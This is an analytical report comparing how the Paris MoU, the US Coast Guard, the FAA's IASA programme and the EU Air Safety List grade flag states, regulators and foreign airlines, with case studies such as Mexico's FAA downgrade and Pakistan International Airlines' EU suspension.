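For 2023–2025, 11 organisations are graded high and 18 medium. Three entries are graded low: the Bulgarian Register of Shipping, the Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping, and a residual group called "Other". The Norwegian society DNV had 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections, while the residual group had 35 in 342.

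### A yardstick well above the average

Inspectors detained ships in about 4.0 percent of inspections across 2023–2025, and the rate hasn't exceeded 4.3 percent in any year since 2016. The 7 percent benchmark is therefore above the average, although the explanatory note describes White List flags as significantly better than average and Black List flags as significantly worse. Four White List flags (Panama, Antigua and Barbuda, Liberia and Barbados), which together account for 30 percent of inspections, have detention rates above the actual average, including 5.9 percent for Panama.

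The gap also means that the grades can miss changes in performance. The detention rate rose from 2.99 percent in 2019 to 4.18 percent in 2025, yet the distribution of flags across the lists stayed much the same. The yardstick for recognised organisations is even looser, at more than four times their average. The Paris MoU noted that serious deficiencies for which these organisations were responsible remained elevated in 2025 without affecting the grades.

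A fixed yardstick still has the advantage of giving every registry a target it can reach whatever the others do, whereas some registries will always be worse than a moving average. Lowering p to the average would also produce odd results with this formula. At 4 percent, Panama's upper limit would be 254 detentions, so its 338 would put it on the Black List along with Comoros, whose detention rate is four times as high. With thousands of inspections, the margin for chance is very thin, so even a modest difference from the yardstick becomes statistically significant. The 7 percent figure makes the White List too generous, but it keeps the Black List for flags that are clearly bad.

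### One detention in a small fleet

The formula works less well for countries with few inspections. Poland and Morocco each had 43, and Morocco is on the Grey List because it had one detention. Poland had none, but the lower limit for 43 inspections is slightly below zero, so strictly even a perfect record wouldn't be enough for the White List. The published table shows the limit as 0 and lists Poland as White. A flag needs about 73 inspections before it can have one detention and still be White.

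As a result, the order of the grades can differ from the order of the detention rates:

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 45 | 1 | 2.2% | Grey |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 372 | 42 | 11.3% | Black |
| Tunisia | 31 | 5 | 16.1% | Grey |

A recital in the European Union's *Directive 2009/16/EC* (2009) asked member states to try to review how the lists are drawn up, to make sure the lists are fair to flag states with small fleets.

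Grey is a reasonable grade for a country about which inspectors know little. One detention in 45 inspections is weak evidence that India's ships are good, and five in 31 isn't quite enough to show that Tunisia's are bad, so the method's wide margin puts both countries on the Grey List. But a well-run ship from a Grey List country can't get low-risk status. Inspectors therefore check an excellent Indian ship more often than an equally good Panamanian one, only because fewer Indian ships call at European ports.

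Countries with fewer than 30 inspections get no grade. Kuwait had no detentions in 26 inspections, but its ships still can't be rated low risk. Gambia is at the bottom of the Tokyo MoU's list, with 19 detentions in 56 inspections, but too few of its ships visit Europe for it to appear on the Paris lists.

### The method planned for July 2027

The Paris MoU intends to change the calculations for flag states and recognised organisations when the amended EU directive takes effect on 6 July 2027. It has explained the new rules for organisations in the Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*, and describes them as consistent with those for flags. The statistical test disappears. An organisation's detention rate, typically over three years, is compared with the overall average:

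- A rate better than the average means high performance.
- A rate equal to the average or worse means medium performance.
- A rate at least twice the average means low performance.

Every organisation will get a grade, however few inspections it has. Separate criteria will apply to those with few inspections, so that a single detention can't immediately put them on the low list.

Inspectors will also link each serious deficiency to the certificate it concerns, instead of deciding whether an organisation was to blame. The detention will count against whoever issued or endorsed that certificate. Several such deficiencies in one detention count once. Inspectors started recording these links in January 2026, so the first grades will use only one year of data, and three full years won't be available until July 2029. I expect organisations' detention rates to rise under this rule, though I expect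 the average they are measured against to rise too.

If the same thresholds apply to flags, the 2023–2025 figures suggest that the low list would start at about 8 percent, twice the average of about 4.0 percent. All ten Black List flags are above that. India, Morocco and Lithuania would move up to high performance, unless the criteria for small numbers prevented it. The largest effect would be on Panama and Liberia, which account for almost a quarter of all inspections and would both drop to medium. If low-risk status still depends on a place on the top list, their best ships would lose it, and inspectors would have to board those ships every year instead of every two or three.

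The new method deals with both weaknesses, but a country's grade will now depend partly on how other countries' ships perform. A country could keep its detention rate steady and still receive a lower grade because the others improved.

The new lists of organisations will be alphabetical and unranked. The Paris MoU says this is because they are used only for the ship risk profile.

### What a grade changes for shipowners

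A Black List flag adds risk points and makes a ship easier to ban. Low-risk status requires a White List flag and an IMO audit of the flag state. All 40 White List flags currently meet the audit condition. It would exclude a country that had good ships but had never let outsiders examine its administration.

One change of grade can affect many owners, as Panama's recent history shows. Panama fell from White to Grey in 2023 and was still Grey in the lists that took effect in July 2024, according to Kaikoumu's *The Paris MoU Committee approved at its 57th meeting the 2023 inspection results*. While it was Grey, no Panamanian ship could qualify as low risk, however good its own record was.

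Fewer inspections also mean fewer chances of an expensive delay. *The Inspection Iceberg*, by the ship-vetting company RightShip, puts the average time lost per detention worldwide in 2025 at 5.6 days.

There is less evidence that charterers and insurers act on the grades. Under the 2009 directive, publicity about substandard ships and companies was expected to discourage shippers from using them. Insurers do follow the lists. For example, Steamship Mutual's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2025 Published* (2026) drew its members' attention to the latest ones. But passing on a list doesn't show that an insurer charges higher premiums because of it, and a ship's own published record should be a better guide than its flag.

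Registries clearly think that owners care where a flag stands on the lists. In Ship Management International's *Sierra Leone Flag moves closer to Paris MoU White List*, the country's registry pointed out that it had overtaken Thailand and the Philippines and would have been White with four fewer detentions. The formula confirms the figure of four, since the limit for 172 inspections is 6 detentions and Sierra Leone had 10. If the Paris MoU drops the ranking for flags too, registries will find this kind of publicity harder.

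### The US Coast Guard's targeting and rewards

The United States isn't a member of the Paris MoU and grades flags more simply. Under the US Coast Guard's *Targeting of Foreign Vessels for Port State Control* (2026), officials divide the number of a flag's ships detained in US ports by the number examined, over three years. A flag goes on a public list of targeted flags if it has more than one detention and its ratio is above the average for all flags, which the Coast Guard sets at 1.0 percent. Listed flags with ratios up to 2 percent are medium risk, and those above 2 percent are high risk.

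The flag is one of several factors that determine how closely a ship is examined. The others include its age and type, its own history, its recognised organisation and its managers. Managers go on a separate list after more than one US detention in 12 months, although companies with at least 25 ships visiting each year can have two detentions before they are listed. Each ship then receives one of three designations. PSC A means a more detailed examination with equipment tests and crew drills, PSC B means a standard examination, and PSC C means the ship isn't targeted, although inspectors may still pick it at random.

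American detention rates are much lower than European ones. The US Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) gives 77 detentions in 8,999 examinations, or 0.85 percent, and a three-year average of 1.00 percent.

Because detentions are so rare and the only allowance for chance is the two-detention minimum, a small flag's ratio can be extreme. MarineLink (2023) reported a ratio of 57.14 percent for Latvia in 2020–2022, which would result from four detentions in seven examinations. The US Coast Guard's *2023 Port State Control Annual Report* (2024) also listed Italy as high risk, although Italy is comfortably on the White list in Europe, with 14 detentions in 817 inspections. The Paris formula handles small numbers better than the US one because it puts doubtful cases in a middle category.

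The US Coast Guard also has a reward scheme, QUALSHIP 21, which ships can join only if their flag state qualifies. Its *QUALSHIP 21 Initiative* lists 22 qualified flags for the year to June 2026, including India, which is graded Grey in Europe. Registries advertise their place in the scheme. Container News' *Marshall Islands secures QUALSHIP 21 status for 22nd consecutive year* reported that the Marshall Islands was the only one of the three largest registries to qualify. The Bahamas, once on the medium-risk list, had one US detention in 2025 and a three-year average detention rate of about 0.56 percent, and expected to regain QUALSHIP 21 status for 2026–27, according to Container News' *BMA records near-record Port State Control performance in 2025*.

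Since May 2026 the Coast Guard has offered a second reward, for individual tankers. Foreign tankers need an examination every year, with a full renewal every second year. In the year between renewals, if a tanker has a good record, officials may now review its file instead of going aboard. A tanker is ineligible for 36 months after a US detention, a proven violation by its owner or operator, or a casualty that raises doubts about its safe operation. The review includes flag state information, but a flag state's good record doesn't override any of these exclusions.

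## How the FAA rates foreign aviation authorities

Under IASA, the FAA assesses a country's aviation authority and gives the whole country one of two ratings. Category 1 means that the authority meets ICAO standards, and Category 2 means that it doesn't. The Paris MoU, by contrast, grades a flag state by the condition of the ships that reach its members' ports.

### What the FAA assesses

The FAA measures a country against ICAO's standards, not American regulations, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica's IASA Rating* (2019). The assessment does not cover security, airports or air traffic control. The FAA's team usually visits at least one airline, but according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013), it does so only to see how the airline and its regulator deal with each other.

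The checklist groups the standards under eight critical elements of safety oversight, which ICAO defined:

1. basic aviation law
2. detailed operating regulations
3. the authority's organisation and oversight functions
4. qualifications and training of technical staff
5. technical guidance and tools for those staff
6. licensing, certification and approval
7. surveillance of the airlines and people it has licensed
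8. resolution of safety concerns.

The first five elements concern whether an authority has the laws, people and instructions it needs, and the other three concern whether it uses them. A country must meet the standards for all eight, so a single failure puts it in Category 2. ICAO audits its member states on the same eight elements. Those audits don't determine which airlines may fly to the United States, but the FAA may reassess a country after a bad result.

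The rating applies only to foreign airlines' flights to and from the United States and to code-shares, in which an American airline sells seats under its own flight number on a foreign airline's plane. In 2022 the FAA reworded the definition of Category 1 because the old one had led the public to think the agency oversaw every airline in a rated country.

### From application to rating

For an unrated country, the process starts when one of its airlines applies to the US Department of Transportation to fly to the United States or carry an American airline's code. Before granting the commercial right to operate, the department asks the FAA whether the country's aviation authority can certify and supervise the airline. Many countries used to request an assessment when they had no airline, or none with suitable aircraft, so a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022) made an airline's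 application a precondition for an assessment. *Kazakhstan Completes Key Aviation Safety Review Ahead of Potential US Flights* (Kemelova, 2026) reports a recent case of a country seeking its first air services to the United States.

The FAA can reassess a Category 1 country at any time. At least once a year, it analyses the risk posed by every rated country. It considers how long ago it last assessed the country, what ICAO's auditors found, whether the country's aviation authority has left safety problems unresolved, and what inspectors have seen on the country's aircraft. It also considers congressional inquiries and the Department of Transportation's current priorities, so politics can have some influence on which countries it reassesses.

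The FAA may raise its concerns informally first, and an authority that settles them can avoid a formal assessment. Otherwise the FAA asks the authority to fill in the checklist before the visit, which is voluntary but speeds up the work. The visiting team has a leader, experts in operations and maintenance, and an aviation lawyer. They spend about a week going through the checklist with local officials and examining a sample of records. The FAA can also replace the visit with other information it considers reliable.

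After the team has written its report, the authority can correct any failings before the FAA decides on a rating. In final discussions, the FAA and the authority review each finding, mark it open or closed, and sign a record of the result. The FAA then notifies the foreign government and publishes the rating. If the rating is Category 1, the FAA sends the Department of Transportation a positive recommendation. The department can then approve the airline's pending application, and an FAA field office issues the operating conditions for its flights.

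A country can keep its rating if it fixes the problems the FAA finds during the period for corrections. In April 2024 the FAA made 82 findings in Argentina, mainly on airworthiness, licences and operations. Argentina corrected them with technical support from ICAO's South American office and kept Category 1, according to Aviacionaldia's *Argentina retains Category 1 in aviation safety* (2025). The process can take a long time. The FAA audited India's authority in October 2021 and reviewed it three more times in 2022, but did not confirm its Category 1 rating until April 2023, according to an Indian government statement cited in EconoTimes' *FAA's Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026).

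### What Category 2 does

The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* and its programme overview set out the consequences:

| Service | Under Category 2 |
|---|---|
| Existing flights to the US by the country's airlines | May continue at their current level, under heightened FAA surveillance |
| New or changed services to the US by those airlines | Barred, except with wet-leased aircraft |
| New code-shares with American airlines | Barred |
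| The airlines' domestic flights and flights to other countries | Outside the rating |

Heightened surveillance may include more ramp checks, which are inspections of aircraft parked at an airport. A Category 2 country's airline may start a new service using a wet lease, in which it hires an aircraft together with its crew. The aircraft must come from a properly supervised American airline or from a Category 1 country's airline that already has permission to fly to the United States. This exception is reasonable because a regulator that the FAA trusts is then responsible for the aircraft and crew.

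The rules for existing code-shares are less clear. The FAA overview limits them to their level at the time of the assessment, which implies they may continue. But when the FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021, it announced that American airlines could no longer sell tickets under their own codes on Mexican-operated flights. An airline planning for a possible downgrade would be safer assuming the stricter rule.

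Category 2 is much milder than a ban on a ship. It does little harm to an airline with no plans to grow in the American market, but a great deal to one that was about to open new routes. It is also awkward for safety, because the FAA lets airlines keep flying the same routes after declaring their regulator inadequate. Extra surveillance reduces the risk, and in an emergency the United States can still invoke the safety clause in its air service agreements.

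### How the rules have changed

In 1994 the FAA began publishing its results, using three ratings. Category 1 meant that a country met the standards, Category 2 meant conditional and Category 3 meant unacceptable. In 1995 the Department of Transportation clarified how it would treat requests for additional services from airlines of countries in the two lower categories. In 2000 the FAA merged Category 3 into Category 2. This made the list simpler, but the ratings no longer distinguish a country with one failing from a country with hardly any oversight.

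In 2013 the FAA started removing inactive countries from the list. These were countries that for four years had no airline flying to the United States, no code-share with an American airline and no significant contact with the FAA. A removed country needs a full new assessment before its airlines can start flying to the United States with their own aircraft.

The 2022 policy shortened this period from four years to two because the FAA had found that its information became unreliable after two years without contact. An old Category 1 rating could give travellers false confidence, and an old Category 2 rating could seem to punish a country that had done nothing since to deserve it.

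The same policy introduced an interim freeze. Once the FAA tells an authority that it has a safety concern and has selected the country for reassessment, it limits the country's direct flights and code-shares to current levels. It also stops accepting certificates and approvals that the authority issues under bilateral safety agreements. One stated aim was to free the process from outside pressure to delay. An authority that delays the talks now prolongs the freeze on its own airlines, but the freeze also restricts those airlines before the FAA has established that anything is wrong.

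Countries placed in Category 2 now receive a corrective action plan and a meeting to set deadlines. They may request a reassessment and can use progress on the plan as evidence that they are ready.

The FAA regards the ratings as evidence that the programme works. Two-thirds of the authorities it first assessed had deficiencies, but by 2022, 90 percent of rated countries were in Category 1. This comparison probably overstates the improvement, because a Category 2 country that stops dealing with the FAA is dropped from the list even if it has not fixed its deficiencies.

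### Mexico's downgrade and recovery

On 25 May 2021 the FAA moved Mexico from Category 1 to Category 2 after reassessing its civil aviation authority, the Agencia Federal de Aviación Civil (AFAC). The FAA said in *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021) that Mexican airlines could keep their existing services to the United States but not add new ones, and that it would scrutinise their flights more closely.

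The failings were mostly in government capacity. According to El Financiero's *¿Adiós a la categoría 1?* (2026), Mexico's transport ministry has admitted that three FAA audits over 15 years found the same problems: too little money for the authority, too few technical staff, out-of-date training for safety supervisors and outdated national law. Airlines suffer the consequences but can't fix any of these problems.

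The ministry at first promised to recover Category 1 within four months, Mexico News Daily reported. A year later, a former executive of AFAC's predecessor said the authority had taken no decisive action. Meanwhile, the FAA signed technical assistance agreements with AFAC and sent expert teams several times, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). The FAA restored Category 1 on 14 September 2023, after nearly 28 months.

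Mexico needed more than its regulator's efforts to regain its rating. Aviacionaldia's *IATA welcomes Mexico's return to the FAA's Category 1 aviation safety rating* (2023) reported that IATA, the airlines' trade association, credited Mexico's Congress as well as the ministry and AFAC. This fits the finding that Mexico's law was outdated, since only legislators could change it.

The downgrade's cost to Mexican airlines is hard to measure. *México a punto de perder categoría aérea* (Sánchez Baños, 2026) cites industry bodies for losses of more than 20 billion pesos, but these were losses to tourism. The column gives the same figure for airlines' losses in the crisis before the downgrade, so it is a poor guide to the rating's effect. Lost opportunities are easier to identify. Mexican airlines could not use their own aircraft to start American services from Mexico City's new Felipe Ángeles airport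 for the first 18 months after it opened in March 2022.

Mexico may soon lose Category 1 again. An FAA team assessed AFAC in August 2026. Quadratín México's *La aviación mexicana recibe informe de la FAA con 21 observaciones* (2026) reported 21 findings out of 339 items checked. The findings concern outdated rules and manuals, training, inspection and staffing. A deputy minister told El Financiero that they were the same as last time. All 21 were still open in early December, and the FAA planned to check progress on 16–18 December and announce the result in February 2027.

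I think the repetition matters more than the number of findings, which is far below Argentina's 82. The threat to Mexico's airlines was strong enough to get the government to meet the standards in 2023, but evidently not to make it keep funding and staffing the authority after the rating was restored. A regulator that bases access on occasional assessments can expect relapses like this, and yearly risk analysis is a sensible response.

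### Costa Rica and Thailand

Costa Rica regained Category 1 a little faster, 21 months after its downgrade. It had held the rating since 1996. The FAA reassessed the country in October 2018, officials discussed the results in February 2019, and the FAA announced the downgrade in May. The FAA restored Category 1 in February 2021.

The FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating in 2015, partly because the country's aviation authority had too few technical officers, and restored it to Category 1 in April 2025, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). During those ten years, the lower rating prevented Thai airlines from adding their own US routes or new code-shares.

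All three governments wanted the rating back, but regaining it took from less than two years to ten. A country can amend a regulation quickly but may need years to recruit and train inspectors. Commercial pressure may also have differed, since Mexican airlines already had a market in the neighboring United States, while Thai airlines had no direct flights there to protect when the rating returned.

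### The ratings in 2025 and 2026

The newest published list, which the FAA dated 18 April 2025, has 84 entries, and only four of them are in Category 2:

- Bangladesh
- Russia
- Venezuela
- the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority, which covers Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines.

Thailand's upgrade is the latest change on the list. In mid-November 2026, the FAA's results page still listed 23 April 2025 as the date of its last update.

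However, the FAA's decisions on its reassessments of Mexico, Kazakhstan and India are pending. India's airlines spent more than a year in Category 2 after a downgrade in January 2014. The FAA's latest visit to India's regulator ran from 16 to 20 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *US FAA begins 5-day audit of DGCA's safety oversight system* (2026). Judging by India's last reassessment, the result could take more than a year.

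### Is it fair for one country to rate the others?

The United States chooses which countries to assess, sends the assessors and decides what happens to their airlines. The published procedure includes no appeal to anyone outside the FAA. Still, the standards are ICAO's, and the safety clause gives the other country the same right to restrict American airlines. In practice this right is more useful to the United States, because few foreign airlines can do without the American market. An independent review of disputed findings would make the process fairer.

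The secrecy of the findings is harder to defend. The public sees only whether a country is in Category 1 or 2, not how many failings there were or how serious they were. AVweb's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating* reported that the FAA downgraded Russia because the country didn't comply with ICAO standards, which is what Category 2 means. Foreign governments share the blame, because they receive the full report and can keep it from their citizens. Mexico's authority has sealed its American audits for five years on national security grounds, according to El Financiero's *¿Categoría 1 aérea en riesgo?* (2026). Publishing at least the result for each critical element would let passengers and other regulators judge how bad a Category 2 country's oversight is. The Paris MoU already publishes far more detail about individual ships.

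A Category 2 rating can also help American airlines commercially, because it stops the rated country's airlines from expanding service to the United States but leaves American airlines free to fly to that country. The Tico Times' *FAA restores Costa Rica's top aviation safety rating* (2021) noted that Costa Rica's downgrade didn't affect American airlines. Mexico's downgrade did hurt those with Mexican partners, because they could no longer sell seats on their partners' flights under their own codes. American competitors without such partners could only gain. A commercial motive doesn't explain Russia's downgrade well, because no scheduled flights were operating between Russia and the United States at the time. These cases show that some American airlines can benefit, but they don't show that the FAA adjusts its ratings to help them.

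Diplomacy can also affect how governments see the ratings. Mexico's president called the 2023 upgrade a sign that relations with the United States were very good, though the FAA would presumably prefer people to see it as evidence that Mexico had trained its inspectors.

The most serious objection is that poor countries may lack the money and specialists to run a full aviation authority. A downgrade doesn't pay for inspectors, and by limiting an airline's growth it may reduce the income that could help pay for them. But a country's rating doesn't depend only on its wealth. Ethiopia, Rwanda and Cabo Verde are all in Category 1, and Israel was once in Category 2, according to International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel's aviation safety rating to Category 1*. Small countries can also pool their resources, as the six Eastern Caribbean states have done, although the April 2025 list puts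 their shared authority in Category 2.

Technical help is therefore essential for the programme to improve oversight and not just exclude airlines. Mexico received it from the FAA and Argentina from ICAO. Since 2022 every downgraded country has been entitled to a corrective action plan, but the FAA can help carry it out only if the two governments make a separate agreement. A country with few inspectors may not get that help if its relations with Washington are poor.

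## How the European Union bans and authorises foreign airlines

The FAA gives a whole country one rating, while the European Union examines airlines individually and can also act against all of a country's airlines. An airline from outside the EU needs a safety authorisation from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) before its first commercial flight there. Inspectors then check its aircraft at European airports. If these checks or other sources reveal serious enough safety problems, the European Commission can put the airline on the Air Safety List, which bans or restricts it throughout the EU.

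### The authorisation every foreign airline needs

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 452/2014* (2014) sets the rules for authorising foreign airlines, based mostly on ICAO standards. An airline applies at least 30 days before it wants to start flying and sends EASA its air operator certificate, the document in which its home authority attests that it can operate safely. EASA also considers accident records, ramp inspection reports and penalties from other countries. It reviews the home authority too, including its ICAO audit results, and refuses the airline if it finds major deficiencies in the authority's ability to certify and supervise.

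EASA takes 30 days to process a simple application once the documents are complete, but it warns applicants that an audit or further assessment can extend this to several months. The authorisation covers only safety. Member states still grant the commercial right to fly, but they can't issue an operating permit to an airline that EASA hasn't authorised.

An authorisation has no expiry date, but EASA reviews each airline at least every 24 months, or every 48 if the airline has a good record and nothing suggests that its home authority is failing. When EASA finds a fault that could lower safety, it gives the airline time to correct it. EASA must limit or suspend the authorisation if the fault is more serious, or if the airline has falsified documents or refuses EASA access to its premises. It must do the same when it has verifiable evidence that the home authority can't supervise to ICAO standards,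 even if the airline has done nothing wrong.

A suspended airline cannot operate its European flights until EASA is satisfied with the corrections. If EASA is still not satisfied after 12 months, it may revoke the authorisation, and it can then wait another nine months before considering a new application.

### Inspections on the ground

National inspectors carry out the ramp inspections. According to OPSGROUP, an information service for flight operators, they prioritise some aircraft, for example when EASA's monitoring has raised doubts about the airline or a whistleblower has come forward. According to an EASA leaflet, they also inspect aircraft without any suspicion, as long as they don't discriminate between airlines.

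EASA's *2025 Ramp Inspection data* (2026) records 10,683 inspections in 48 countries, covering 1,229 operators. Nearly half the inspections were of European operators, because member states also check one another's airlines under the programme. An average inspection covered 44 items, and inspectors made 9,844 findings. About a fifth of these were in category 3, the most serious. After a category 3 finding, inspectors can require a repair before take-off, restrict how the aircraft flies, or ground it.

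The immediate loss is therefore like that from a ship's detention, with one aircraft stuck until someone fixes it. In the longer term, the airline's authorisation is at risk. EASA can authorise an airline that still has open ramp findings, but it may treat them as a sign of a wider problem and investigate.

### How an airline gets onto the Air Safety List

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005) created the list of banned airlines and sets out the evidence that can justify a ban. Evidence against the airline can be serious safety deficiencies, a ban in another country, or a poor plan for correcting known faults. Evidence against its home authority includes a refusal to cooperate or an inability to enforce safety standards. According to EUbusiness, airlines are judged against international standards, which are sometimes looser than the EU's own, and the list can include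 EU airlines.

The Commission decides which airlines to ban after a committee of aviation experts from the member states votes on its proposal. At least every three months, the Commission must consider whether the list of banned airlines needs changing. If an airline poses an obvious and serious risk, the Commission can impose a provisional ban, which it must take to the committee within 10 working days. A member state can also ban an airline from its own territory immediately, but must then ask the Commission to consider a ban for the whole EU.

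A full ban bars an airline from EU airspace as well as EU airports, and EASA must revoke any authorisation the airline holds. According to the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List*, a banned airline may still sell flights on aircraft wet-leased from an airline that isn't banned. The aircraft may even carry the banned airline's colours. Ticket sellers must therefore tell passengers which airline will operate their flight.

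To have its ban lifted, an airline needs verifiable evidence that it has permanently fixed its deficiencies, and usually that its home authority now supervises it properly. It can apply to EASA for an authorisation while the ban is still in force. If the ban covers all its flights, EASA's assessment must include an audit. EASA does the audit only if the airline agrees to it and seems to have a chance of passing, and if EASA's staff would be safe. EASA sends the results to the Commission and can't issue the authorisation until the Commission lifts the ban.

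### Full bans, restrictions and country-wide bans

The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) gives the figures after the 48th update, which took place in June.

| Measure | Airlines | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all airlines certified in a country | 126, from 16 countries | No flights to, from, within or over the EU |
| Ban on individual airlines | 28, of which 22 are Russian | The same |
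| Operational restriction | 2, Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo | Flights to the EU only with specified aircraft types |

The 16 countries include Nepal, Armenia, Libya, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. More than four-fifths of the 154 banned airlines are on the list because of failings in their national regulator. The actual number of banned airlines may be higher, because a country-wide ban also covers airlines that the Commission does not know about.

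Many of the airlines the Commission lists don't fly to Europe. It lists them partly to warn Europeans who might fly with them elsewhere. For example, sanctions had already shut Russian airlines out of EU airspace when the Commission listed them in 2022. In a Eurobarometer survey from early 2026, only 8 percent of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline. But only 12 percent check the list before flying, so the warning mostly depends on travel agents and tour operators passing it on.

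### The airline's right to be heard

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/660* (2023) requires the European Commission to disclose the essential facts to an airline and allow it 10 working days for written comments before imposing a ban. The airline may also ask to present its case to the committee in person and bring its home authority. In urgent cases the Commission can impose a provisional ban without disclosing anything first.

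Air Express Algeria's case took a year. The dates are in the European Commission's *Rozporządzenie wykonawcze Komisji (UE) 2026/1317* (2026), the Polish text of the regulation that made the June update. The airline applied to EASA for an authorisation on 2 June 2025. EASA refused on 19 December because the airline couldn't prove it ran a crew training programme. In March 2026 the Commission told the airline and the Algerian authority that the case was going to the committee, which heard both on 19 May.

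At the hearing, the authority said the airline had fixed everything except for one department it still had to set up, which would be ready in September. The airline said the work would take until the end of the year. The committee concluded that the authority didn't know the state of an airline it was supposed to supervise, and the Commission banned the airline on 8 June. The hearing was useful to the Commission as well as fair to the airline, because a review of documents alone might not have exposed the contradiction.

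When the Commission bans several airlines from one country, they have weaker rights because the Commission can meet its duty to disclose by informing their home authority. A competent airline may therefore depend on an incompetent authority to pass on the case against it.

### Indonesia, 2007 to 2018

Fatal crashes of an Adam Air flight in January 2007 and a Garuda Indonesia flight in March drew attention to Indonesia's safety record. In July the EU banned every airline certified there, about 50 in all. None of them was flying to Europe at the time, but the ban stopped Garuda, the national airline, from returning and served as a warning to European travellers to avoid Indonesian airlines within Indonesia.

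The Commission let them back in stages:

- In July 2009 it removed Garuda, Mandala Airlines and two smaller operators, Airfast and Premiair. Garuda resumed flights to Amsterdam in June 2010.
- In July 2010 it removed Indonesia AirAsia and Batavia Air.
- In June 2016 it removed Lion Air, Citilink and Batik Air.
- In June 2018 it removed all the rest.

The EU lifted its ban on Garuda, Indonesia's national airline, after two years, but the last Indonesian airlines stayed banned for eleven. The early exemptions gave each airline a reason to improve without waiting for the others, but left the smaller airlines banned until the Commission trusted the Indonesian aviation authority. They may also have reduced the pressure on the government, since the national airline could already fly to Europe again.

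### Pakistan International Airlines, 2020 to 2025

On 22 May 2020 a Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) aircraft crashed in Karachi, killing 97 of the 99 people aboard. On 24 June Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 pilots had dubious licences, many because someone else had sat their exams. EASA suspended PIA's authorisation from 1 July because it no longer trusted Pakistan to certify and supervise airlines to ICAO standards, and because it had an unresolved finding about PIA's own safety management.

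Pakistan eventually cancelled far fewer licences than the minister's figure suggested, but the reason for the suspension remained. If an authority can't say which of its pilots are qualified, a foreign regulator can't rely on even its genuine licences.

EASA initially suspended PIA for six months, but the suspension lasted almost four and a half years. In late 2023 the European Commission (2023) was still consulting the Pakistani authorities and airlines. EASA lifted the suspension on 29 November 2024 and authorised a private Pakistani airline, Airblue, at the same time. PIA flew to Paris again on 10 January 2025. The Commission continued to monitor Pakistan. The English text of the June 2026 regulation, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1317* (2026), lists Pakistan among the countries whose safety situation the Commission reported to the committee.

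The suspension alone kept PIA out, and the Commission didn't add the airline to the Air Safety List over the licences. EASA could impose the suspension within a week of the minister's speech, without a committee vote. The suspension was also narrower than a country-wide ban, because it applied only to airlines that held an authorisation.

### Do country-wide bans punish good airlines?

The EU can ban an airline because its government employs too few inspectors, even if the airline trains its pilots well and maintains its aircraft carefully. Like the Mexican airlines after the FAA's downgrade, the airline can't fix that itself. It has some reason to complain, especially as it may not hear the Commission's case directly.

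The usual reply is that an air operator certificate is only as reliable as the authority that issues it. Foreign regulators can't inspect every airline, so they rely on certificates. If an authority certifies almost any airline, its certificates don't help foreign regulators tell safe airlines from unsafe ones.

Kyrgyzstan provides unusually direct evidence for this reply. The Commission banned all its airlines in October 2006 and lifted the ban in June 2026. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the Kyrgyz authority reassessed every airline under a new aviation code, and the number of active certificates fell from 21 to 8. Some of the 13 lost certificates may have belonged to airlines with little business left. Even so, a foreign regulator that had accepted all 21 at face value would mostly have been accepting airlines that couldn't meet, or didn't try to meet, a proper test. But the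 ban also shut out any of the remaining eight airlines that had been safe for years.

The EU responds to the complaint by exempting airlines that prove they meet safety standards. Angola shows how much work this takes. The Commission banned the country's airlines in November 2008 and freed two of them, TAAG Angola Airlines and Heli Malongo, from all restrictions in April 2019. By November 2024, EASA had put TAAG under intensified surveillance because of serious unresolved problems. An audit in April 2025 found 16 failings. A second audit a year later confirmed that an important earlier failing had been resolved but found 12 new ones. The Commission also sent the Angolan authority four formal letters between June and December 2025 and still didn't have complete answers by March 2026.

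An exemption therefore requires EASA to keep doing part of the home regulator's work. That is reasonable for a national airline with regular European flights, but EASA could hardly do it for all 126 airlines under country-wide bans. The country-wide ban is a fair default as long as airlines can realistically earn an exemption, and the Commission could make it fairer by sending its case for the ban to every airline it can identify.

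However, the EU doesn't respond consistently to weak aviation authorities. ICAO's audit of Algeria in February 2025 found serious failings in licensing and supervision, and by May 2026 the country's aviation authority had carried out only 12 percent of its plan to correct them. The Commission still banned only one Algerian airline and gave the others priority for ramp inspections. The regulation allows this because it requires the Commission to judge each case on its merits. But it sets no threshold for when an authority is too weak, so other countries can't easily tell why they were treated differently.

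### A ban in Europe, a freeze in America

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject of assessment | Each airline and its home authority | The home authority |
| Existing flights after a bad result | Stop under a ban or suspension | Continue at their current level |
| A good airline with a weak regulator | Can earn an exemption | Shares its country's rating |
| Airlines that don't fly there | Can be listed as a warning | Dropped from the ratings after two years of inactivity |
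| Who answers the findings | The airline, its authority or both | The authority |

The American freeze is a weak response to immediate danger. The FAA moved Pakistan to Category 2 in July 2020, the month EASA's suspension took effect, but PIA had ended its scheduled American flights in 2017. If PIA had still been flying to New York, the downgrade alone would not have stopped it.

Europe can also vary its response more than the United States can. EASA can put an airline under intensified surveillance and temporarily limit it to its current fleet and routes, which is close to what Category 2 does, and can suspend the airline if that fails. The United States has to use powers outside IASA to stop existing flights.

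Indonesia is an example of how this difference affects well-run airlines. The FAA downgraded the country in April 2007, three months before the EU's ban, and restored Category 1 in August 2016. The EU's ban was harsher than the downgrade, but the EU let Garuda fly to Europe again seven years before the airline could start its own flights to the United States.

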